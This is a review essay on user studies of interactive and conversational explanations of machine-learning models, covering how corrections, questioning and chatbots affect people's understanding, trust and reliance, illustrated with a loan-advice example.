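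The feedback changed nothing during the session. When the researchers applied it to the weaker classifier afterwards, labels raised its accuracy to 83.6 per cent and words to 86.2 per cent. Seeing the classifier's own words beforehand made almost no difference to these gains. The results may not carry over to lending, because most people know which words suggest baseball but few loan officers could say how much weight a missed payment deserves.

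In Ghai and colleagues' study, 20 labels raised the early model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points in all three groups. The later model was already about 80 per cent accurate, and 20 more labels changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So people's corrections helped most when the model had learned very little, and a bank shouldn't be using a model at that stage.

### Does the user understand the model better?

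Kulesza and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants how the classifier would sort some short messages and why, and gave points only for the reasons. The group that could correct words scored 52 per cent higher than the labels-only group. However, those who could correct words also had a list of the classifier's words during the test, which the labels-only group lacked. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, where the list would have helped most.

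Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected the prediction. The group with explanations scored 1.8 out of 8 on this, even though the explanation was on their screen, and the other group scored 0.6. The experiment introduced explanations and word corrections together, so it can't show which improved understanding.

*EXMOS* (2024) compared explanations of a whole model while people adjusted it. It found that the tools for changing the training data also helped people understand the system, by encouraging them to explore it. The study did not test those tools on their own, and it recommends that later research do so.

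Some users also expect models to correct themselves without feedback. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 82 per cent of the people who gave feedback expected the classifier to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong, which was reasonable because the researchers had told them it would learn from their feedback. But 53 per cent of those who gave no feedback expected the same, and only 13 per cent of that group pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from. A loan officer who believes that models correct themselves may see a mistake and not report it.

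### Does trust match accuracy?

Correcting a model might make people more critical of it, because they have to look for its mistakes. It might instead give them a sense of control, so that they trust the model more even if their corrections have no effect.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) gives the best evidence that correcting makes people critical. The researchers showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a program had supposedly marked the faces. Some participants had to fix the marks and believed that the program learned from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right. The researchers had actually made the marks themselves, so accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80, or fell from 90 to 70 regardless of what participants did.

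People who fixed the marks trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether it was getting better or worse. They had not become better judges of the program. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to spend time repairing them.

Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), casts doubt on how general this finding is. It first repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing part of the earlier data, but this time separated fixing the marks from believing that the program would learn. Neither had a reliable effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the abstract says giving feedback lowered both. People who fixed the marks did judge the program's change over time more negatively.

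Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected the five words it gave as reasons, some corrected only its answers, and some gave no feedback. Participants' trust in the classifier and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ reliably between groups. All three groups thought the classifier was improving, even though its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent and the no-feedback group had no reason to expect any change.

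Honeycutt and colleagues think the text task produced different results because choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, so correcting them feels more like shaping the classifier than repairing it. But they acknowledge that the results may have differed because the text task, unlike the face task, showed people reasons for each answer.

Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment supports the sense-of-control explanation. Giving feedback on the weak classifier raised trust and reduced frustration, even though no participant had seen the classifier improve. Participants who gave feedback by naming words trusted it more than those who gave no feedback, yet rated it as less accurate. They may have been trusting the improved version they had been promised. That would have been sensible if the promise had been true, but it would be a mistake to trust a system for the same reason when its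 feedback button does nothing.

With the strong classifier, giving feedback did not raise people's trust overall. People who had to name words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation.

Seeing a model's reasons seems to do more than correcting the model to match users' trust to its quality. All of Ghai and colleagues' participants taught the model, but only those who saw explanations trusted the later version more than the early one (2.99 against 2.42 out of 5) by a clearly larger margin than participants who did plain labelling. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, explanations lowered trust in the weak classifier and had no clear overall effect on trust in the strong one.

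Teso and Kersting's questionnaire supports the same conclusion, though it had only 17 respondents, all students. They corrected nothing themselves, but watched a small image classifier being taught in three sessions. The classifier made the same predictions in each session. Without explanations, 35 per cent of the students believed it had learned the right rule. The share was 65 per cent when the explanations eventually showed the right rule and 12 per cent when they did not.

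These are all judgements of a model as a whole, so they don't show whether people can tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Who should be allowed to correct a shared model?

An email sorter may belong to one person, who decides which folder is correct and puts up with any mistakes. A loan model is shared, so one officer's change to a weight also affects applicants whom other officers advise. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback can make a model worse, and note that methods for editing models typically assume high-quality feedback from experts and use it to constrain what the model does.

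None of the experiments above had several people correcting the same model, so the rules for this rest on argument more than evidence. An applicant should be able to challenge her own record, but her obvious interest in the weights is a good reason not to let her set them. Officers see many applications and are well placed to notice a bad reason, but they should propose changes rather than make them. The bank could favor proposals from officers who do well on past cases with known outcomes, since knowledge of the task made such a difference in Ghai and colleagues' study.

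Suppose one officer wants a weight of 0.2 on missed payments and another wants to keep 0.8. Averaging the two gives 0.5 and the applicant's score is −0.3, so the advice is still to refuse. If the officers disagree about how well missed payments predict default, repayment records are a better guide than an average. But the officers may agree on the prediction and disagree about whether the bank should penalise someone for missing a payment while in hospital. Somebody accountable for the bank's lending policy has to decide that, because repayment records can't resolve it.

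Old corrections can also conflict with new data. If more labelling brings the real count for "ice" to 20, the user's 9 imaginary occurrences make up less than a third of the total, down from nine-tenths. To stop corrections from fading, EluciDebug raises the imaginary count in proportion, here to 180. That makes sense for somebody's own email. In a shared model, it would also protect a mistaken correction from the evidence against it, so letting corrections fade seems the better default.

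Corrections can remove a bias or add one. Some participants in Ghai and colleagues' study questioned why being female counted against a person. But a loan officer might excuse missed payments more readily for applicants from a familiar neighbourhood, and each excuse could sound reasonable on its own. The bank would notice this bias only by comparing corrections across groups of applicants.

### Checking a correction before it affects other people

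A sensible first check is to rerun past applications with the proposed change and list those for which the advice would change. EluciDebug does something similar on a small scale, showing how many messages contain a word before the user adds it and highlighting messages whose predicted topic has just changed. An officer who meant to help one applicant may reconsider her correction if she sees that it would reverse the advice for 400 people.

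The bank can then compare the new advice with how loans turned out, but it knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money. A correction that leads to more approvals mostly affects people the bank used to refuse, so there may be no records to check it against. The bank might have to lend to a small number of them to find out whether they repay.

The other problem is that the records may contain the flaw the officer is trying to correct. In the paper-form example, predicting that people who applied on paper will fail to repay and people who applied online will repay is right for 60 of the 100 past borrowers. Ignoring the form and making the same prediction for everyone is right for only 50, so a check on these records would reject a good correction. The bank needs records from branches where the form was unrelated to repayment.

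If the correction passes, the bank can run the old and corrected models side by side on new applications for a while, without showing officers the new advice, and have a second person review the cases where the two models give different advice. The bank should also be able to withdraw the change. Teso and colleagues list some methods that apply users' rules to a model's output without changing the model. Such a rule is easy to remove, and the bank could try it in one branch first.

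All this takes time, which conflicts with the principle of always honouring feedback. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to disregard it. The interface should therefore show the officer that her correction is waiting for review and has not yet changed the model, and later show her what the bank decided and why.

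## Do people understand a model better when they can question it?

A loan officer can propose a sensible correction only if she knows how the model behaves, and knowing this would also help her when she simply takes its advice. Questioning the model seems an obvious way to learn this, but few researchers have tested whether it works. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) cite a systematic review of dialogue-based explanation in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* and write that researchers mostly collect people's opinions of a system and seldom measure what they have learned.

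Experiments that test people use "understanding" to mean different abilities, such as looking up a fact while the interface is open, predicting the model's output after it has closed, or recognising the limits of an explanation. A loan officer who can quickly look up the effect of a missed payment may have forgotten it by the next application.

### Trying out an admissions model

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested 199 online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The study's algorithm sorted applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Like the loan formula, it was a weighted sum, but with 15 inputs.

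Two groups could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while two others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One group in each pair also saw a chart of how the weighted inputs added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the inputs.

Participants then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, or which category the algorithm would choose. Others asked what would happen if a particular input increased, with the input's name hidden so that people couldn't answer from the general belief that better grades help.

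| What people could use | Correct answers, out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable inputs and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes. Their calculation appears to count the control group among the static groups, which makes both figures somewhat too large. Based on the averages in the table, which follow from their other results, the gain was 1.5 to 1.8 answers and took 4.2 to 4.4 extra minutes. Browsing fixed applicants without a chart was not reliably better than reading the list, although Cheng and colleagues write that every interface beat the list.

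Groups with higher scores also spent more time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of changing inputs from the benefit of spending longer on the model. Cheng and colleagues also say people used the interfaces to answer the quiz questions. If the interface was still open during the quiz, someone with adjustable inputs could find out which of two changes helped more by trying both, without needing to have learned anything beforehand.

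People who could adjust the inputs also rated their own understanding higher. The chart improved scores but did not make people feel they understood more, perhaps because it showed how complicated the algorithm was. No interface changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Several participants objected to a machine deciding admissions at all, and a better explanation of the algorithm would not have addressed that objection.

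### Looking up facts

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard, in a study of 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person used one tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model and the other to answer five similar questions. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. People could also reply that they could not determine the answer.

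| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed (%) | 74.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| Correct, of those completed (%) | 66.1 | 91.8 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Correct, of all questions (%) | 49 | 79 | 46 | 94 |

People took a median of 76.3 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. The difference is large, but people had the tool in front of them throughout, so it shows how easily they can find facts about a model. Slack and colleagues did not test what people remembered afterwards.

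Part of the difference came from navigation. Health workers made about 27 of their 57 dashboard mistakes (47.4 per cent) on two questions about the most important inputs for an individual patient. To answer these with the dashboard, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs themselves, whereas TalkToModel returned the ranking in reply to one question. But they still made more mistakes on the other dashboard questions (30) than they made with TalkToModel in total (roughly 16).

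The professionals correctly answered every question they completed with TalkToModel, but only 54 per cent said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. People checking a model for faults have good reason to want the data, because a quick answer covers only the question they asked.

The user study in *SimXAI* shows that these results depend heavily on the questions and on the quality of the conversation. With the original TalkToModel, lay participants got 59.0 per cent of their answers right, less than Slack and colleagues' health workers did with the dashboard. Some of the newer questions required several turns, which may explain part of the gap. A new conversational layer made participants far more accurate and reduced the number of turns they needed for each correct answer from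 2.70 to 1.32. Both versions let people ask whatever they liked, so the gain came from replies that addressed their questions.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) repeats the comparison with explainerdashboard using a newer chat assistant, and gives both interfaces the same model and explanation methods. But only five of its ten participants passed the quality checks, too few to show whether chat still has the advantage that Slack and colleagues found.

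### Predicting the model without help

A simulation task is a harder test because people have to apply what they have learned to particular cases. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and explained to them a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first classified a set of people by intuition. In the learning phase, they guessed the model's prediction for a person, saw the actual prediction with explanations, and then predicted the result for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they guessed the model's prediction for each person in the first set, without help.

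One group chose questions from a menu during the learning phase, and the answers appeared one after another in a chat window. The other group got a written report with all the available answers at once, in the same order as the menu. Participants could not type their own questions, so there was no risk of the system misinterpreting a question.

The menu group did better in the final test, with a Mann-Whitney U of about 1,003. Pairing each of the 53 menu users with each of the 54 readers makes 2,862 pairs, and U is the number in which the reader scored higher, counting each tie as half. That is 35 per cent of the pairs, which leaves 65 per cent in the menu users' favour. At the first test, before any explanations, the menu users' share was 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would mean no difference.

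That is a moderate advantage, since the reader still did better in about one pair in three. The reported p-value of about .004 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly .008, which is still fairly strong evidence.

The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were in their final predictions. They also did about equally well on the altered cases during the learning phase. Readers may have been able to apply the report immediately to a nearly identical case but less able to use it in the final test. Their final scores were moderately correlated with their initial scores (0.43), and Mindlin and colleagues note that readers often kept their original predictions.

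The exclusions are a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues analysed responses from 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They dropped those who did not finish, failed every attention check or rushed, which is common practice in online studies. They also dropped anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance", an input the researchers had made up and that had no effect on the predictions. But people who cited it had misunderstood the model, and the study was meant to measure such misunderstandings.

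This rule may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. The report listed work-life balance as the least important input, so readers who cited it had missed or ignored something on the page. Menu users saw that information only if they asked a question that brought it up. The groups ended up almost equal in size, but they may still not be comparable, and it is hard to say which one the rule favoured. An analysis of everyone who finished would show how much the result depends on the rule.

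Mindlin and colleagues also compared the questions of 15 menu users whose scores rose by at least three points with those of 15 who did not improve. Those who improved asked more questions, typically starting with which inputs mattered most and then asking what would happen if one input changed. The others more often started by asking about single inputs and stopped sooner. A loan applicant following the successful pattern would first learn that the missed payment lowered her score most, then ask how a clean record would change it.

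This doesn't show that teaching people this order would help them, because motivated people may both ask more and learn more, and people who did badly on the first test had more room to improve. People are also poor judges of which answers help them. Both groups rated the answers about changing a single input as the least useful, although the high gainers had asked for them more often.

The gains may also depend on the kind of data. Mindlin and colleagues ran a pilot with 80 computer science students, using a diabetes model whose inputs were all numbers. The students had trouble remembering the relevant thresholds, which varied from patient to patient, so the main study used mostly categorical data, such as occupation. The loan model's inputs are also all numbers. Its weights are the same for every applicant, but an officer using a more flexible model would face the same difficulty as the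 students.

### Asking an expert

In a free conversation, people can ask about anything, including what the words on the screen mean. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether such conversations help with explanations of image classifiers. Their 120 participants, all students or staff at one university, saw five images. For each image, three neural networks gave the same answer, and the explanation highlighted the parts of the image each network had relied on. Participants had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

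Half of them then discussed a different image in a chat with what they believed was a computer system, but a human expert was typing the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, reading the explanation on their own. Everyone then answered the same five questions again. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| | LIME, before | LIME, after | Grad-CAM, before | Grad-CAM, after |
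|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the expert | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reading alone | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Compared with reading, the chat raised the share of correct choices by 0.12, or about 0.6 of a question out of five, for both explanation methods. Before the chat, people rated their understanding of LIME at 4.0 out of 7 and of Grad-CAM at 4.2, even though they chose correctly more than twice as often with Grad-CAM. Both ratings rose by about 1.3 points after the chat. People's ratings of their own understanding were therefore a poor guide to how well they could use the explanations.

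Judging by the transcripts, the chat may have helped because people could ask about basics they had misunderstood. Of the 397 questions people asked, 180 concerned basic concepts of machine learning or of explanation methods, and another 91 concerned how the explanation methods worked. Only 42 asked for a different kind of explanation or for a comparison with one. Several people thought the heat map showed real heat, and one asked how the system could measure it when the animal in a picture wasn't generating any. Others thought LIME was the model that classified the images. Another 15 minutes with the same page would probably not correct such mistakes.

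Because a human expert answered the questions, the experiment shows what a good tutor can achieve. Today's language models can explain what a heat map is, but it takes a different skill to recognize a misunderstanding from an oddly worded question and correct it first. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot would have that skill.

Zhang and colleagues also chose the images so that the more accurate network had the more sensible explanation, such as one highlighting a cat's head and body but not the background. This was reasonable for testing whether people could read an explanation that contained the answer, but participants may have learned only a simple rule of picking the network that highlights the animal. That rule can fail, since in Viviano and colleagues' medical networks the best-looking heat maps did not reliably go with the best performance. People's trust in the explanations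 rose by almost 0.8 points out of 7 after the chat, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether that trust was warranted.

### Misreadings that survive a conversation

Answering a question doesn't always correct the mistake behind it. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people without training in machine learning studied a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves that each showed how the applicant's score would change as one input varied. Seven assumed that the inputs named in the counterfactual had mattered most for the original score. All nine judged an input's importance from the shape or steepness of its curve.

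The loan model shows why the curves mislead. The applicant's score changes by 0.10 for each thousand of debt and by 0.04 for each thousand of income, so the debt line is steeper. But compared with the average applicant, her income lowered her score by 0.2 and her debt lowered it by only 0.1, because her income is further from the average than her debt is.

The interviewees then saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered every question. They tended to rely on the explanation they found clearest and treat the others as confirmation. One interviewee couldn't make sense of the attributions and kept using the curves to judge importance. An ordinary explanation chatbot didn't reliably help either. One person read an attribution from the chatbot but still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right explanation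 but hadn't pointed out that the earlier counterfactual couldn't answer the question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that explains what the explanation on the screen can't show and then presents one that can. If somebody looking at a curve asks which input mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't show this and then presents an attribution. They tested it on 316 people in three groups. One group used the full chatbot, another used a restricted version that only explained the limits of what was on the screen, and the third had no chatbot and saw the explanation with a short note. Everybody then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

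| Correct answers (%) | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, all questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Attribution, questions it can answer | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Attribution, questions it can't answer | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Curves, questions they can't answer | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

(The first row doesn't quite fit the two below it, which imply overall scores of 44.3 and 71.6 per cent for the first and last groups. The overall gain for attributions is almost the same either way.)

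Answering "cannot tell" more often could explain only part of the improvement in people's scores, because with attributions they also got more of the answerable questions right. Without a chatbot, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer, so a quiz with only answerable questions would have greatly overstated their understanding.

The experiment doesn't show that the help has to come in a conversation, because it had no group that used an ordinary chatbot and none that read the same warnings and extra explanations on a fixed page. It also tested whether people understood the explanation, but not whether they could go on to predict the model's output.

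Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, and they asked 11 or 12 in total, so most barely exceeded the minimum. A busy loan officer might ask one question or none, and would then get none of the corrections, because the chatbot detects misreadings from the questions people ask.

### What produces the gains

Longer time on task alone could explain the results of Cheng and colleagues, but not those of the later experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' study, readers spent as long with the explanation as the average chat lasted, yet learned almost nothing. In *Explanation Navigator*, people who used the full chatbot scored much better than those who used the restricted version, though both groups took about as long over the whole study (16.2 and 15.7 minutes). Extra time seems to help when it gives people new information, which a fixed page soon stops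 providing.

Pacing and choice are harder to separate. The menu users in Mindlin and colleagues' study saw one answer at a time and chose which came next, and either could explain why they outscored the people who read a static explanation. A study could separate the two by adding a third group that sees the answers one at a time, in the order a menu user picked. If that group did as well as the menu users, designers could get the benefit by splitting a static explanation into steps.

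Being able to choose questions may not account for most of the gain in understanding. Some menu users learned little from the questions they chose, and the interviewees who could ask the ordinary chatbot for any explanation often kept their misreadings.

The best-supported reason questioning helps is that people get an answer to the question they actually have and a correction of any mistake behind it. The hidden expert could offer this, and the full chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* was designed to. A live conversation isn't necessary if designers know the common questions in advance. In a small experiment reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), people with a language-model assistant later answered 50 per cent of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47 per cent for people with a page of prepared answers,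 a difference well within chance.

A bank could therefore begin by collecting the questions its officers ask and putting the answers next to the explanation, starting with what the numbers are compared against and what they can't show. It would then need a conversational interface mainly for questions nobody had foreseen.

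## Do people who can question a model make better decisions with it?

Understanding a model better doesn't guarantee better decisions, so researchers also need to measure the decisions themselves, such as whether a loan officer approves the right applicants. In two large experiments, people who could question the model were not reliably more accurate than people who had a static explanation or a dashboard. The results that favour interactivity come from easier or quite different tasks.

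Advice from a fairly accurate model can improve people's decisions by itself, so a test of whether questioning the model helps needs a comparison group that gets the same advice but can't ask about it.

### Changing a defendant's details

Liu and colleagues tested what-if exploration on three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and picked the person's profession from five options. The model for each task was a weighted sum, like the loan formula.

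Half of the test cases resembled the model's training data, and half didn't. The court models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so the dissimilar cases were younger defendants. The profession model was trained on longer biographies, so the dissimilar cases were short ones. Liu and colleagues expected people to catch more mistakes on dissimilar cases, where the patterns the model had learned might not apply.

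| Correct without working together (%) | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Everyone practised on a few cases and then judged 20, ten of each kind. One group had no help at any point. Two groups practised with static explanations, and one kept them while judging. Three groups practised with interactive explanations and then had either no help, static explanations or interactive ones while judging. The static explanations coloured each input or word according to how it affected the prediction. The interactive explanations also listed the model's weights and let people alter a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

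Interactive explanations did not reliably improve accuracy over static ones in any task, on either kind of case. With biographies, people generally did better when they had help on the screen while judging, whether it was static or interactive. With defendants, no kind of help made a reliable difference. This is less surprising for the younger defendants, because the models were right about them only 55 or 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

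Each condition had 216 people judging ten cases of each kind, so the margin of error for a difference between two conditions was about 3 percentage points. The experiment would very likely have detected a gain of 7 points, but it could easily have missed a gain of 2.

People with interactive explanations were no better at resisting wrong predictions either. In the pretrial task, the group that could use the what-if controls while judging agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, though not significantly more than the group with static explanations. On familiar defendants, this group agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Other groups showed the same tendency, but the difference was statistically significant only in this one.

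In both court tasks, people who had interactive explanations while judging were still more likely to call the help useful than people who had static ones. The interactive groups also spent longer on the study, 12 minutes compared with 7.

Some people may have gained little because they didn't know what to do with the controls. In a pilot, 15 participants either ignored the controls unless prompted or played with them at great length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added a video and a counter of how many cases the person had explored, which is more guidance than most software offers.

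### Did the controls reinforce bias?

Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may strengthen biases people already have. They base this on an exit question that asked people which three inputs had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than people with static ones. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often.

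This is worrying, but it doesn't establish that the controls made anybody more biased. The analysis was exploratory, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. Race was also one of the three inputs most closely correlated with reoffending in these data, so Liu and colleagues concede that naming it may be partly justified. Some people may also have named race because they had seen that the model used it, since the interactive screen listed the model's weights and the static one hid them.

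If the controls led people towards the wrong inputs, people using them should have made more mistakes when they overruled the model. They did in the pretrial task, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A more direct test would show people two defendants who differ only in race and compare their decisions with and without the controls.

### Five versions of a loan adviser

He and colleagues directly compared dialogue with a dashboard. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, first alone and then with a model's advice. They chose the applications so that the advice was right on seven and wrong on three. One group saw the advice with no explanation, another had the dashboard, and a third had the menu-driven dialogue.

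A fourth group used a chatbot for what He and colleagues call an evaluative dialogue. Participants had already named the three inputs that mattered most to their first decision, and the chatbot steered them towards checking how the model used those inputs. If a loan officer had based her decision on income, for instance, the chatbot would offer to show how income affects the prediction. The fifth group typed questions freely to an agent running on GPT-4.

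| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu dialogue | Evaluative dialogue | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions right (%) | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Final decisions matching the advice (%) | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 |
| Switched after first disagreeing (%) | 31 | 57 | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

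The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The menu group's 5-point lead over the group without explanations is weak evidence of a benefit, but its 2-point lead over the dashboard group is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points. Every group averaged below the 70 per cent that a person would have got right by accepting every piece of advice.

The interfaces changed reliance far more than accuracy. All four reliably raised agreement with the advice and lowered RSR, the measure of holding firm when the advice is wrong. RSR was also reliably lower with the agent than with the dashboard. Only the menu group had a reliably higher RAIR than the group without explanations, and the overall test for RAIR (p = .026) did not meet the stricter threshold of .0125 the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses.

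The first two rows of the table are enough to work out how well each group told right advice from wrong. Write r for the share of right advice that people followed and w for the share of wrong advice. Because seven of every ten pieces of advice were right,

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

agreement = 0.7r + 0.3w

Adding the equations gives r, and subtracting them gives w:

r = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

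w = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu dialogue | Evaluative dialogue | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (%) | 76 | 86 | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| Wrong advice followed (%) | 70 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 93 |
| Difference (points) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

Rounding could shift these differences by up to 2 points, and chance variation between people could shift them by considerably more. Still, they show no sign that any interface helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. On average, people with the agent rejected about 1.1 of their ten pieces of advice, and about 0.9 of those rejected pieces were correct.

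Nearly all of the menu group's small lead in accuracy could have come from deferring more often to a model that was usually right. By the same arithmetic, someone who followed a random 89 per cent of the advice would get about 66 per cent of the decisions right. The menu group, which followed that much, got 67 per cent right.

The results for the agent need some caution. He and colleagues added that group later as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so comparisons with it aren't based on random assignment, unlike comparisons among the other four groups. Its participants also spent an hour on a study that paid a fixed £4 plus 5p for each right decision. They may have spent some of that hour waiting, since the software made an average of 13 calls to the language model for each application. Tired or impatient people may accept advice more readily, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

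He and colleagues state in their abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but they found no significant advantage on either. They describe their hypothesis about trust as partly supported because the averages for two of the dialogues were marginally higher on one scale. The agent group was significantly worse than the dashboard group at naming the inputs that mattered to the model. Dialogue didn't reliably make people feel more engaged either.

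### Can we read RAIR and RSR as rates?

Each person received only three pieces of wrong advice, so at most three cases could count towards their RSR, and some people probably had none. If people's first answers were right half of the time when the advice was wrong, about one person in eight would have no qualifying case. He et al. do not say how they scored these people.

Suppose three loan officers each receive three pieces of wrong advice. The first initially answers two cases correctly and keeps one of those answers after seeing the advice, for an RSR of 0.5. The second initially answers one correctly and keeps it, for an RSR of 1. The third's initial answers all match the wrong advice, so she has no correct answer to keep. The average RSR is 0.75 if she is left out and 0.5 if she is scored as 0. Pooling the cases gives 0.67, because the officers kept two of their three correct initial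 answers.

The published numbers can't be pooled rates of this kind. In a yes-or-no decision, either the person or the model is right whenever they disagree, so the overall switching rate should fall between RAIR and 1 − RSR. For the group without explanations, those limits are 0.35 and 0.43, but the switching rate is 0.31. For the menu group, the limits are 0.60 and 0.77, but the rate is 0.58. The researchers may have averaged a separate ratio for each person, or assigned a 0 to people without a qualifying case.

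RSR would probably still be lower with the agent either way. If one person in eight in every group had wrongly received a 0, correcting this would raise RSR from 0.57 to 0.65 without explanations and from 0.11 to 0.13 with the agent. People were also randomly assigned to groups and gave their first answer before seeing the advice on that application, so the number of qualifying cases should be similar across groups. But an RSR of 0.11 does not necessarily mean that people kept their first answer in exactly 11 per cent of such cases. He and colleagues have released their data and code as *User Interaction Dataset*, which should allow others to check how RSR was scored.

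### A result that should not count twice

A later study appears to confirm these findings in another field. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, with no explanation, a dashboard or a chatbot. The detection system was wrong on six of the alerts. The reported RSR fell from 0.57 with no explanation to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot.

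All twelve of the drone experiment's averages for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match those of He and colleagues to two decimal places, and so do all twelve standard deviations. The test statistics are also identical, including 38.26 for RSR. He and colleagues' statistics come from 306 people in five groups, while the drone experiment had 57 people in three. Two experiments with different people making different decisions would not produce the same numbers throughout.

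The main exception is accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues report as 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with the chatbot, compared with 65 and 63 per cent in the loan study. Yet the test statistic for accuracy is again the same as in the loan study. Unless Nguyen and colleagues can explain the match, their table provides no independent evidence about dialogue and reliance.

### Correcting a model that is often wrong

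People have more to contribute when a model has faults they can recognise. Kruschel and colleagues built such a model on purpose by training it on too little data. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, season and time of day, but it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

The 42 participants saw the model's predictions and a plot of how each input contributed to them, and then made their own predictions. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. During practice, one group could question a language-model assistant, while the other could read a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups then made the final predictions, which determined their bonus, without this help or any feedback.

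On average, people with the assistant missed the true number by 100.7 rentals, people with the fixed page by 97.9, and the model alone by 120.6. Participants overall did reliably better than the model, which rarely happens in this field, but the two kinds of help gave similar results. The two groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong, with 34 per cent correct for the assistant and 31 per cent for the page.

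The experiment can't show whether either kind of help contributed to beating the model, because every participant also had the plots and the feedback. Most people know that few people cycle in very strong wind, so they could have corrected the worst predictions from common sense. A loan officer would find it much harder to notice that her model gave debt slightly too little weight.

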